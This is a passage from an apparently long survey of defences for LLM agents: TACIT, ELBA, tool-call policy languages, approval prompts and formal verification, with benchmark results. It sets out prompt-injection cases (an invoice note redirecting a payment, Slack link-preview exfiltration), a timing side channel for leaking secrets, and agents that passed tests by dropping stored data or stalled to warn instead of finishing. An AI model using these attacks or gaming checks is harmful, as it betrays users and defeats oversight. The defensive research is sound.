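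Safe mode does not track exceptions, the errors that interrupt a running program. Even division by zero causes one, so declaring them all in types would be impractical. An exception thrown inside `map` could include a secret in its error message, so TACIT catches it at run time and hides the message.

### Two output channels

TACIT treats the cloud-hosted model that writes the programs as untrusted, and possibly even working with the attacker. The model must therefore never see a secret, although its user may want to. The user and the model see the same text when a program prints an ordinary value, but when it prints a classified value, the user's terminal shows the contents and the model receives only `Classified(****)`.

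Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract. The agent's program reads the file and passes the sealed text to a second model that the user trusts, typically one running locally. The program then prints the summary, which is also sealed. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the agent can calculate the length with `map` and print it without receiving the number. The summary stays sealed between turns, but access to the folder ended when the first program finished.

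As in the dual-model pattern, instructions hidden in the contract never reach the model that writes the programs, though they could still distort the summary. Unclassified files get less protection because the cloud model reads their text and may follow an injected instruction, but any program it writes still has to compile.

### TACIT's own tests

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with 10 prompt injections, and added 11 tasks in which the user tried to obtain the secrets. In six of these, the user posed as someone with authority, such as an administrator replacing passwords in an emergency. Each of two models attempted all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` wrappers and once with them as plain text. The table shows how many trials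 leaked a secret.

| Model | Attack | Leaks with types | Leaks without types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt injection | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious user | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Prompt injection | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious user | 0 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

Without the wrappers, 98.5% of Claude's trials and 91.6% of MiniMax's were secure. Ten of the 13 leaks came from malicious users, so this test is better evidence about hostile requests than about prompt injection, which Claude resisted completely even without the wrappers. The design predicts the zeros in the third column. They show that the system worked against attacks on the model's judgment, including some that supplied ready-made Scala code for reading the secrets, but the attacks did not test the compiler for flaws.

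The wrappers did not lower completion rates on the 12 legitimate tasks. Claude completed 99.2% of trials with the wrappers and 83.3% without them, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with them and 88.3% without. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Claude's large gain came from their setup. Without the wrappers, Claude often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

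They also used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop, to check whether writing typed Scala makes agents worse at ordinary work. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Shop, tool calls | Shop, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
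| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Odersky and colleagues credit the small gains to the compiler's error messages and to tools that return structured values instead of raw text. Some of the improvement may come from writing programs at all, because the comparison agents made single tool calls. The customer records in this test were also ordinary values, not classified ones, so the results show that these models can write typed Scala but not how well they would serve customers whose details they couldn't read.

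On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools, a difference of five bugs. Odersky and colleagues think the drop occurred because fixing these bugs depends heavily on shell commands, which are awkward to express through TACIT's library.

Compiler errors cause little delay. On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs needed a retry, depending on the model and domain, and those programs averaged fewer than 1.4 retries. Compiling a typical program took less than a second. One common mistake was writing a price such as "$50" in a formatted string, where Scala treats the dollar sign as the start of a variable name.

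### The invoice in TACIT

Odersky and colleagues also wrote a TACIT interface for a banking agent. In it, `readFile` returns classified text, while `sendMoney` needs an ordinary string for the recipient. A function called `prompt` sends text to a separate model. An agent asked to pay `invoice.txt` might write this program, shown here without the amount and other details:

```
val text = readFile("invoice.txt")
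val account = text.map { t => prompt("Which account? " + t) }
sendMoney(account, ...)
```

The compiler rejects the last line because `account` is a `Classified[String]` and not a `String`. The agent might then move the payment inside `map`, where the account number is available as an ordinary string:

```
text.map { t => sendMoney(prompt("Which account? " + t), ...) }
```

Whether this compiles depends on how the developer declared `sendMoney`. If making a payment requires a capability, the function isn't pure and the compiler rejects it. Like a strict label, this blocks genuine invoices as well as the attacker's note. The agent could still display the file on the user's secure channel and let the user type in the account number.

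The published version of `sendMoney` lists no capability, and the agent's instructions warn that side effects inside `map` happen immediately, so the payment appears to compile. The separate model reads the attacker's note and returns "9902", which sends the money to the attacker. Allowing such payments may well be deliberate, since a banking agent that could never act on a file would fail many of its tasks.

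TACIT mainly guarantees secrecy, whereas the invoice attack targets integrity. The project's documentation, reproduced on Glama's *TACIT* page, acknowledges this limit. An agent can't read a classified file of login keys, but it can seal its own text and overwrite the file with it. An attacker might use this to add a key and gain access to the computer. Operators can prevent this by making classified files read-only.

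### ELBA's expected types

A type can also record where a value came from. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate this with ELBA, in which a developer writes the whole application in Haskell and calls the language model through one function:

```
agent :: Defs -> Prompt -> t
```

`Defs` lists the functions and types that the model's program may use, and `Prompt` contains the task. The result can have any type `t`, which Haskell usually infers from the surrounding code. For example, if the application sorts the results of an agent call by date, the agent has to return a date. ELBA sends the expected type to the model along with the prompt, checks the returned program, and runs it only if the types match. The expected type also makes the task clearer, because a prompt such as "parse this" could otherwise mean several things.

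Their main example is an agent that searches the computer science database DBLP and writes a bibliography. Language models sometimes invent references, so the developer wants every entry in the file to come from the database. In simplified form, the agent's tools have these types:

```
dblpSearch       :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib     :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile  :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
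```

A search returns DOIs, which identify papers. `dblpFetchBib` turns a DOI into a `Trusted Bib`, the only kind of entry that `appendToBibFile` accepts. `Trusted` works much like Google's `TrustedSqlString`. The library hides the code that creates trusted values, so an agent's program can't apply it to an entry the model made up.

The agent could still try to skip these tools and write to the file with Haskell's standard `writeFile`. The developer prevents this by requiring the agent's whole program to have the type `BibIO ()`, which allows only the three operations above and pure computation. `writeFile` belongs to `IO`, so a program that uses it doesn't compile.

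A developer could get the same guarantee from a tool that fetches an entry and writes it to the file in one step. But to find the earliest of 50 papers, an agent would then have to read the entries itself. With ELBA, the agent's program can sort the entries by year and write only the first.

Zhou and colleagues gave 100 bibliography tasks to ELBA and to an ordinary agent with a web search tool, both using Claude Sonnet 5. A citation counted as hallucinated if its authors, year or DOI were wrong. The ordinary agent hallucinated 19 of 1,002 citations and ELBA none of 925. The ordinary agent also made about four times as many model calls as ELBA and read about 65 times as much text. These differences aren't due to types alone, because the ordinary agent wrote its citations from search results and memory, while ELBA copied them from a database. A single tool that both fetched and wrote the citations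 would probably have prevented the errors too, but Zhou and colleagues don't report testing one.

In the invoice example, a payment tool could likewise accept only a `Trusted Account`, which comes from the user's supplier records, so account 9902 would never reach it. But unlike an integrity label, `Trusted` doesn't record what led the agent to choose a particular record, so the attacker's note could still redirect the payment to a different supplier on file.

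### Paths and sub-agents

ELBA can limit access to files with a type called `Path`. A program starts with a `Path` for one folder and can narrow it with the operator `//`, but it can't turn an ordinary string into a `Path`:

```
readRIO (root // "input.txt")        accepted
readRIO "/etc/passwd"                rejected by the compiler
readRIO (root // "../secret.txt")    compiles, but fails when it runs
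```

The third line fails because `//` works out the real location of the file, following any links, and refuses to leave the folder.

Zhou and colleagues contrast this with coding agents that check shell commands against lists of permitted or forbidden text. In March 2026, a fault made Claude Code check only the first of several commands joined by `&&`. Even without such a fault, an agent that can run Python may be able to use it to open a forbidden file, because rules about shell commands don't apply there. ELBA's compiler checks the types in the whole program, so it doesn't need to recognise every way of writing a dangerous command.

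A single call to `agent` produces one program, but an agent often has to see a result before deciding what to do next. In ELBA, the program can call another agent and include the result in that agent's prompt. For instance, the bibliography agent might fetch one paper and ask a sub-agent whether the search terms need changing.

The sub-agent inherits the policy automatically, because Haskell gives any call inside a `BibIO` program a `BibIO` type. The parent can impose a stricter policy by requesting, for example, a plain `String`, which prevents the sub-agent from having any effects. The parent can't loosen the policy, because an `IO` program doesn't fit inside a `BibIO` one. A sub-agent that has read an attacker's text therefore has no more power than the agent that called it.

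Zhou and colleagues prove that adding agents to a language preserves any property its types guarantee about the sequences of visible tool calls a program can make. They replace each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the type of the program it returns, and runs that program only if the type is right. The returned program may also call agents, so they repeat the argument for those calls, with a limit on how deeply calls can nest. The proof assumes nothing about the model's behaviour, so the result holds even if an attacker controls the model.

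The theorem carries over only the guarantees that the language already provides. It does not prove that the Haskell compiler is correct or that a developer chose suitable types. Some Haskell libraries, including LIO, perform some checks at run time, so a well-typed program that uses them can still stop before it finishes.

Compiler errors were also rare with ELBA. In tests with four recent models, an agent call needed 0.1 retries on average, and only 7 of 2,688 runs failed because the model could not write a program that compiled.

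### What well-typed programs can still do

The compiler doesn't check whether a program does what the user wanted. VirtusLab describes an agent that was asked to tidy a photo collection and deleted every picture. If the agent has permission to change the photo folder, a program that deletes the photos has the same type as one that sorts them. Odersky and colleagues say that TACIT isn't meant to prevent such errors or catch wrong answers.

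TACIT also does not prevent leaks through timing. An agent could pass `map` a pure function that runs for ten seconds if a key starts with "A" and finishes at once otherwise. The agent could then tell whether the key starts with "A" by measuring how long its program took. Odersky and colleagues describe this as a way to leak a single bit, but a hostile model could leak more by submitting many such programs.

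Outside commands are a larger gap, because the compiler checks only the Scala program that starts them. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing a few specific commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical. Even a short list needs care, because `sbt`, Scala's build tool, runs code from the project's build file, which a coding agent can often edit.

TACIT's guarantees also depend on how the operator sets it up. The project page, lampepfl's *TACIT*, recommends disabling the agent's built-in tools for files, shell commands and websites, since the agent could otherwise read a secret without writing any Scala. Later versions let a program send sealed data to an approved website, for example to log in with a secret key. The program lists the sites it will use, and the operator can limit which sites are allowed. If the operator sets no limit, only the program's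 own list applies, according to the documentation that Glama reproduces. A hostile model could then list an attacker's site.

Both systems have a compiler in their trusted base. Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` function lets code with side effects be typed as pure, so ELBA relies on Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language that excludes such functions. TACIT's trusted base also contains the program that runs the compiled code, the local model, and a shared library of about 1,000 lines. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the core of capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues still lack a proof that safe mode as a whole provides its intended guarantees.

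The Scala project describes capture checking as experimental but "quite mature", and the compiler's safe mode is newer. An early release of TACIT searched the text of each program for forbidden patterns instead of using safe mode. Text search has some of the same weaknesses as Claude Code's command rules. Later releases can use both safe mode and the text search.

*Making the AI agents safe with Scala* (Biały and Warchoł, 2026) presents CapybaraClaw, an always-on agent that VirtusLab and TACIT's designers are building on TACIT. Its materials include later hacking exercises that used frontier AI models to find exploits against TACIT itself. These exercises test the compiler and library harder than the 131 trials did, because the attackers in those trials mostly tried to persuade a model to hand over secrets.

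## Rules checked before each tool call

TACIT and ELBA work only with agents that write their actions as typed programs. Many agents instead request one tool call at a time, and the harness can check each call against a list of rules before running it. An ordinary program outside the model applies these rules, so an attacker's text may change which call the model requests but not how the program checks it.

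Suppose the user's address book holds two accounts, 4417 for the printing firm and 5820 for a caterer. The policy for the invoice task could then be:

```
allow read_file     when path == "invoice.txt"
allow send_payment  when account in ["4417", "5820"] and amount <= 5000
```

The agent reads the file, follows the attacker's note and requests a payment. The decision looks like this:

| | |
|---|---|
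| Recorded history | The user's request, then `read_file("invoice.txt")` and the text it returned |
| Proposed call | `send_payment("9902", 9500)` |
| Rule for this tool | Allow if the account is 4417 or 5820 and the amount is at most 5000 |
| Verdict | Refused |

The checker checks the call's arguments against the rule's conditions, finds that 9902 isn't on the list, and refuses the call because no other rule allows it. The harness returns an error message, and the agent can try again with the right account. This particular rule doesn't depend on the history. It also stops the attack in which the file contains a false account number but no instruction. But it blocks payment of a genuine bill from a new supplier until the user adds that supplier, and it lets the attacker inflate the printing firm's bill to $5,000.

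### Four rule languages

*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024) presented an early language of this kind, from the company Invariant Labs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) and *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) each introduced a language with the same name as the paper. Amazon Web Services (AWS) originally designed Cedar to decide what an application's users may do (*Cedar*, 2024), and now applies it to agents too.

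| Language | What a rule can refer to | If no rule applies | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Messages, tool calls, their results and their order | The call runs | Developers |
| AgentSpec | The proposed action, the user's request and earlier actions | The call runs | Users and developers, or a language model |
| Progent | The tool's name and arguments | The call is refused | A language model for each task, plus fixed rules written by people |
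| Cedar | Who is calling, the tool, its arguments and other facts about the request | The call is refused | Security and operations teams, who can start from plain English |

None of the four attaches labels to data as FIDES and LLMbda do. Invariant comes closest, by looking at the order of events.

### Rules about earlier events

This Invariant rule objects to any payment made after the agent has read a file:

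```
raise "payment after reading a file" if:
    (out: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)
    out.tool is tool:read_file
    call is tool:send_payment
```

The arrow means the first event came before the second. Before each call, the analyzer tries every matching pair of events in the history and raises an error if one pair meets all the conditions. The arrow doesn't show whether data moved from the file into the payment, so the rule blocks payments prompted by genuine invoices as well as those prompted by the attacker's note. The rule therefore behaves much like a single label for the whole conversation. A developer could add a condition to limit the rule to payments to accounts outside the address book.

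Balunović and colleagues used such a rule against a leak they had confirmed in two widely used agents. An agent summarised customer feedback and sent the summary to its user on Slack. An injected instruction made the agent include a link containing the feedback, and when Slack fetched a preview of the link, it sent the feedback to the attacker's server. Their rule blocks Slack messages with previews once the agent has read a document, however the attacker words the instruction. They report case studies like this one but no benchmark score.

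Invariant's conditions can also call Python functions, including detectors for personal information and secret keys. A rule that relies on a detector is only as accurate as the detector. People can also make mistakes when writing rules. One of the paper's examples is meant to stop an agent from emailing personal information to anyone except the document's owner. As printed, it uses `==` instead of `!=`, so it would block only emails to the owner.

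A standard Cedar policy considers only the current request. For rules about earlier events, AWS created a second language, Dogwood, which builds on Cedar. AWS gives an example that allows a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has retrieved within the past hour. A shortened version for the invoice might be:

```
permit send_payment when temporal {
  formerly within 1h find_supplier::response{
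    output.account: context.input.account }
};
```

A rule can let the agent pay an account only if a supplier lookup returned that account number earlier in the same session. According to InfoQ (2026), the checker then has to store events, its decisions can take longer as the record grows, and Cedar's tools for analysing policies don't work on conditions that depend on earlier events. Agents also make several calls at once, and a rule that is correct for calls in sequence can fail when they overlap.

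### Refusing by default

Invariant and AgentSpec policies mostly list what an agent must not do, so they allow actions that nobody anticipated, whereas Progent and Cedar block them. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. However, *How We Built Cedar* (2024) notes that Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, so a `forbid` rule with such a fault blocks nothing. Cedar's validator helps catch these faults by checking rules in advance against a description of the application's data.

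AgentSpec's approach gives more choice about what happens next. Wang and colleagues use the example of an agent that must ask before sending money outside the family, which adapts easily to the invoice:

```
rule @inspect_payment
trigger send_payment
check   !is_in_address_book
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A developer writes `is_in_address_book` as a Python function. Instead of asking the user, the rule could stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the model reconsider, though the last option returns the decision to a model that the attacker may have fooled.

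Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for a test in which users gave a coding agent 25 kinds of risky instruction. For two kinds, the agent's code did not contain the flaw. For the other 23, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, and the researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. With AgentSpec, a robot agent completed none of its hazardous tasks, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Checking the conditions took under three milliseconds on average for the coding and robot agents. The researchers knew the risks when they wrote these rules, so the results show that AgentSpec can express rules against known risks, but not that its users would foresee those risks.

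### A new policy for each task

Whether a call is safe often depends on the task. An assistant needs `send_email` to write to Alice but not to summarise an inbox, where the tool would mainly help an attacker. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else, and revise it as the agent learns more.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes a policy that allows three more tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a further revision allows messages to that name only. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows `send_email`, so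 the call fails, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The model that revises the policy reads untrusted text too, and the same email might persuade it to add `send_email`. Progent guards against this with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

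```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, whatever the model has read.

Shrinking the policy isn't always safe. In the invoice example, the user's request doesn't give an account number, so the first policy might allow payments to any account. After reading the attacker's note, the model could narrow this to account 9902. The solver would accept the change because the old policy already allowed that payment. Progent lets organisations and users write fixed rules that take priority over the model's, and a rule against paying accounts outside the address book would block this payment.

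On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o agent, and Progent reduced this to 1.0%. On the ASB benchmark, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility changed little on either benchmark. In both tests the system automatically approved every expansion of permissions, so the results measure how well GPT-4o wrote policies, and the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to them. The first policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, and careful human review of all new permissions reduced it to zero. Most failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

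*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies and cover only tool calls. An attacker can still distort the agent's answer to its user.

### How often models write the wrong rule

Few people want to write policies by hand. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an AWS service for agents that translates plain English into Cedar, then checks the result for rules that are too permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy. These checks can't confirm that the policy matches what its author intended.

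Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, measured how often it does. In one of their requirements, a finance manager can pay invoices only in business hours. Each invoice also needs approval, except when the manager is on the company's own network. An obvious first attempt, in simplified form, is:

```
permit payment when business_hours && invoice_approved
permit payment when corporate_network
```

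This is valid Cedar, but the second rule also allows payments at midnight. The exception was supposed to replace only the approval:

```
permit payment when business_hours && (invoice_approved || corporate_network)
```

On 375 test requirements, GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 97.9% of the time and Claude Opus 5 every time. But only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's were fully correct. A policy counted as wrong if it failed even one check, though the average policy passed over 70% of its checks. Each model had one attempt and no feedback. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for this job got 46.9% fully correct.

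Models write correct policies more often when a solver gives them feedback. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) first breaks the requirements into small statements, which a person or another model approves one by one. It uses these to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. A solver then looks for a request that the draft policy gets wrong, such as a midnight payment from the corporate network, and the model tries again. This produced a policy equivalent to the known answer in 178 of 200 test cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. The solver compares the policy only with the approved statements, so it cannot catch mistakes in them.

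Rules written by a language model can block too little or too much. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, the rules stopped 87.3% of risky code but only five of the eight driving violations. Some covered only the sensitive files named in o1's examples. Another, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned the robot from pouring anything, including water for a houseplant.

Rules that block too much can appear to work well. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a model to translate an 88-rule medical policy into Cedar. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of an agent that already had the hand-coded protections. In runs without an attack, the new rules blocked 85 of the 86 that tried to change a patient's record. Mondl and colleagues, who work at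 Sondera, present this as broader coverage of the policy, and the rules that fired most often did require a confirmation that the policy demands. But they didn't measure how well the agent could still do its tasks, and a rule banning every change would have blocked all 86 runs. They warn that developers tend to switch the protection off when policies are too narrow.

### Shell commands and sandboxes

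A rule about `send_payment` is reliable because the tool has separate fields for the account and the amount. A shell command is a single string, and the same action can be written in many ways, so rules that match its text are brittle, as Claude Code's faults with `ping` and joined commands showed. Progent has the same problem when an agent's only tool is a shell, because its rules can then check only the command's text. AgentSpec's coding rules also inspect program text, which partly explains their false alarms. For example, they flagged all 24 programs that loaded pickled data, though none was harmful.

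Zhou and colleagues, who built ELBA, add that such rules don't match what users want to say. A user thinks "the agent may change files in this folder", but gets a request to approve a long chain of commands that switches folders, edits a setting, runs a test script and saves a log.

An operating-system sandbox can enforce the user's version because it controls access to the file itself, however the command is worded. But it usually confines a program to a fixed set of folders and network addresses, and its rules don't distinguish between suppliers or customers. If the agent may contact the bank, the sandbox can't tell a payment to 4417 from one to 9902. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new ability. An agent that runs commands and makes payments needs a sandbox for the commands and argument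 rules for the payments.

### Approval fatigue

When no rule settles a case, the harness can ask the user. Too many requests cause confirmation fatigue, which Prudentia is meant to reduce and Anthropic calls approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work.

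Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with a classifier, a language model that reviews each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. The classifier may do better than a tired user, but it doesn't guarantee that an unsafe action will be blocked.

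Fixed rules can reduce the number of approval prompts. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. But its perfect score with human review came from reviewers who removed every unsuitable permission, and a user who approves everything gets the 1.0% result instead. The content of the prompt also matters. A user asked to approve `send_payment("9902", 9500)` has to remember the printing firm's account number to judge the request. With the address-book rule, the harness can prompt the user only about unfamiliar accounts and state that 9902 isn't in the address book.

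## Languages that require a proof with the program

The address-book rule stops a bad payment when the agent requests it. In verification-aware programming, a developer instead attaches the rule to the payment function and has a tool prove, before the program runs, that no call will break it. The developer writes a contract for each function that states what must be true when other code calls the function and what the function guarantees when it finishes. A prover checks the code against the contract for every possible input and rejects any code it can't show to be correct.

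Creusot's *Quickstart*, the guide to a prover for Rust, begins with a function that adds one to a number. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
#[requires(x < i64::MAX)]
#[ensures(result == x + 1)]
fn add_one(x: i64) -> i64 { x + 1 }
```

The `requires` line limits what the caller can pass in, and the `ensures` line states what the function guarantees in return. Adding one to `i64::MAX`, the largest number an `i64` can hold, would overflow, so the proof fails if the developer leaves out the `requires` line. Random tests would almost certainly miss the overflow, because only one of about 18 quintillion inputs triggers it.

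### The payment rule as a contract

Verus adds similar contracts to Rust. The payment rule might look like this, with the body of the function left out:

```
fn send_payment(account: u64, amount: u64)
    requires
        account == 4417 || account == 5820,
        amount <= 5000,
```

Suppose an agent's program takes both values from the invoice:

```
let (account, amount) = read_invoice("invoice.txt");
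if account == 4417 && amount <= 5000 {
    send_payment(account, amount);
}
```

Verus has to establish that the `requires` conditions hold at the call. The file could contain any numbers, so the proof obligation covers all of them:

```
for every account and amount:
  if    account == 4417 and amount <= 5000
  then  (account == 4417 or account == 5820) and amount <= 5000
```

This is true, so Verus accepts the program. Without the `if`, account 9902 and $9,500 would be a counterexample, and Verus would reject the program before it could run on any invoice. The attacker's note can still change what `read_invoice` returns, but nothing in the file can make this program pay account 9902.

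Verus turns each obligation into a formula and gives it to an SMT solver, the kind of program that Progent uses to compare policies. Because a loop may run any number of times, the developer has to state a condition that holds throughout it. For a loop that pays invoices from a fixed budget, the developer would state that the total paid never exceeds the budget. Verus checks that this holds before the first payment and that each payment preserves it. In Lean, by contrast, a person or a model writes the proof as a series of steps, and Lean checks each one.

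Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, wrote the same small program in both languages. It stores a set of numbers compactly in 64-bit words. For *d* possible numbers it needs *d*/64 words, rounded up, which a programmer would normally calculate as `(d + 63) / 64`. Verus rejects this formula because `d + 63` overflows when *d* is one of the 63 largest values, so Crichton had to round up another way. Lean accepts it because its natural numbers have no upper limit. Crichton wrote most of the specifications by hand and used AI heavily for the proofs.

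### Letting a model do the proving

Few developers wrote proofs with their programs in the past because proofs took too much work. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, lists the old obstacles: unfamiliar languages, a need for specialists, and proofs that could take years and grow many times larger than the code. Kuiper's GPU kernels still need such long proofs.

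Models can now write many of these proofs, and developers don't have to trust the model because the checker applies the same rules to every proof. Unlike Google's safe coding, a proof can therefore protect against a hostile author, as long as the author can't change the contract or add assumptions.

Models are also writing more of the code that needs checking. CRA's *Beyond Code* (2026) finds that model-written code often works but is frequently insecure. Tests are a weak defence when the agent that wrote the code also writes them, because they tend to match what the code does rather than what the user wanted. Lorica's *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (2026) mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, a change that passed the tests.

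Lorica contrasts this with lean-zip, a data compression program written in Lean. Its proof shows that compressing and then decompressing any data returns the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster and had to restore the proof whenever a change broke it. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust program. Other compression libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory.

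Trying to prove a program correct can also expose bugs. According to Lorica, Boris Cherny of Anthropic asked Claude to apply formal verification tools to the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A few prompts led to 16 proposed fixes. This work doesn't prove the whole toolkit correct, but many of the defences in the previous sections depend on this kind of harness code.

### Verifying an agent's plan

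An agent's plan is a program too, so a harness can verify it before running it. In *Guardians of the Agents*, first published in 2025, Meijer proposes that the model write its whole plan in advance as a list of tool calls with named results. The harness checks the plan against a policy and runs it only if it passes.

Meijer's example is an assistant asked to fetch and summarise a user's emails. The model writes the plan before the harness fetches any mail, so an instruction hidden in an email can't change the plan. But the model reads its tools' descriptions while planning, and an attacker may have written one of them. In the example, the email tool's description contains an instruction to send summaries of all emails to an outside address, and the model adds that step to the plan.

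The policy forbids any flow of data from `fetch_email` into the body of a message to someone outside the company. A code-analysis tool such as CodeQL or Semgrep can trace the data through the plan and find the forbidden path, so the harness never fetches the mail. FIDES and LLMbda enforce similar rules, but only while an agent runs.

The worked example needs only this kind of tracing. For harder conditions, such as which files a plan may delete, Meijer suggests using the SMT solver Z3 or the language Dafny. In a later talk, *Return of the Theorem* (2026), Meijer describes using a solver to check plans against business rules written as if-then statements.

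*Guardians of the Agents* is a design proposal and contains no test of security or utility. Meijer expects agents to reason better when they plan in code, but notes that nobody had formally measured the effect. Like the dual-model pattern, the method works poorly when the agent can't know what to do until it has read a file.

### Bend and Truss

Bend is a new language for programs that people may never read. A project keeps its most important rules in a file called `LAWS.bend`, and a model writes the proofs in `PROOF.bend`. Bend's website demonstrates this with a game that nobody should be able to win:

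```
law you_cant_win:
  for moves: List<Move>
  board = replay(start(), moves)
  is_won(board) == False{}
```

The law requires that no list of moves, replayed from the start of the game, produces a winning board. In the demonstration, a user asks Claude to make the board wrap around at the edges, which makes the game winnable. Without the law, the change goes live, but with the law in place the proof fails, and Claude has to keep trying until it adds a wall and proves the law again.

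The proofs rule out, at most, bugs that break a stated law, although the website says that merging a bug is "mathematically impossible". For example, a version of the game that ignored every move would satisfy `you_cant_win` but would be unplayable. The website also warns users to expect bugs in Bend itself, and a bug in the proof checker could cause it to accept an invalid proof.

The suggested setup also relies on the agent to enforce the laws. The agent's instruction file tells it to run the proof check before committing code, but a model can ignore that instruction or weaken the laws. A team that wants a guarantee has to run the check on a server the agent doesn't control and require human approval for changes to `LAWS.bend`.

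Bend's makers report that, on an Apple M4 Max, checking takes at most a second and programs run nearly as fast as C on one core. Their published measurements don't cover how many mistakes the laws prevent in real projects.

The software executive Bret Taylor released a prototype of another language, Truss, in November 2026. The project page, finiteloop's *Truss*, describes it as designed for software written by agents, but this aim is not evidence that Truss programs have fewer security flaws.

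### How often models succeed

*AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, November 2026) reports the newest success rates. Li and Wang gave eight coding agents 159 Rust programs, averaging 171 lines, with specifications written by people. A tool translated each program into Lean, and the agent had to prove that the program met its specification. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 73.0% of the programs, including 89.2% of the smaller ones and 50.0% of the larger ones. GPT-6 Sol came second with 18.9%, and the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 3.8%.

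Unfamiliar tools cause part of the difficulty. When Li and Wang gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a general guide to the translation tool and its libraries, its total rose from 17 programs to 51. The guide didn't help with any of the 34 programs about graphs (networks of connected points), which need long arguments about loops and recursion.

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents in August to write both the code and the proofs for 43 whole repositories, with 90 minutes for each. One specification, for a bank ledger, requires a new account to have a balance of zero. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting satisfied 87.3% of all specifications but completed only 27 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. The number of completed repositories matters more for security than the percentage of specifications satisfied, because a single unproved specification may be the one that would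 have ruled out an attack.

In five cases, agents completed a repository by replacing a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one. The new code was correct but less efficient.

*P3* (2026) sorts benchmarks by what the model has to write. The table uses that division, with older scores collected by Li and Wang.

| Benchmark | What the model writes | Best model tested | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
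| DafnyBench | Proof | Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% |
| Vericoding | Code and proof | GPT-5 | 17.9% |
| AlgoVeri | Code and proof | GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.7% |
| Vero | Code and proof for a repository | GPT-5.5 | 62.8% |
| AutoSpec | Proof | Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.0% |

DafnyBench uses Dafny, where a solver does part of the proving. The other scores are for Lean. The three older benchmarks allowed five to ten attempts or rounds, while most agents in the AutoSpec test could make 100 tool calls per program. The higher recent scores therefore reflect more time and better tools as well as better models.

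### Contracts that leave something out

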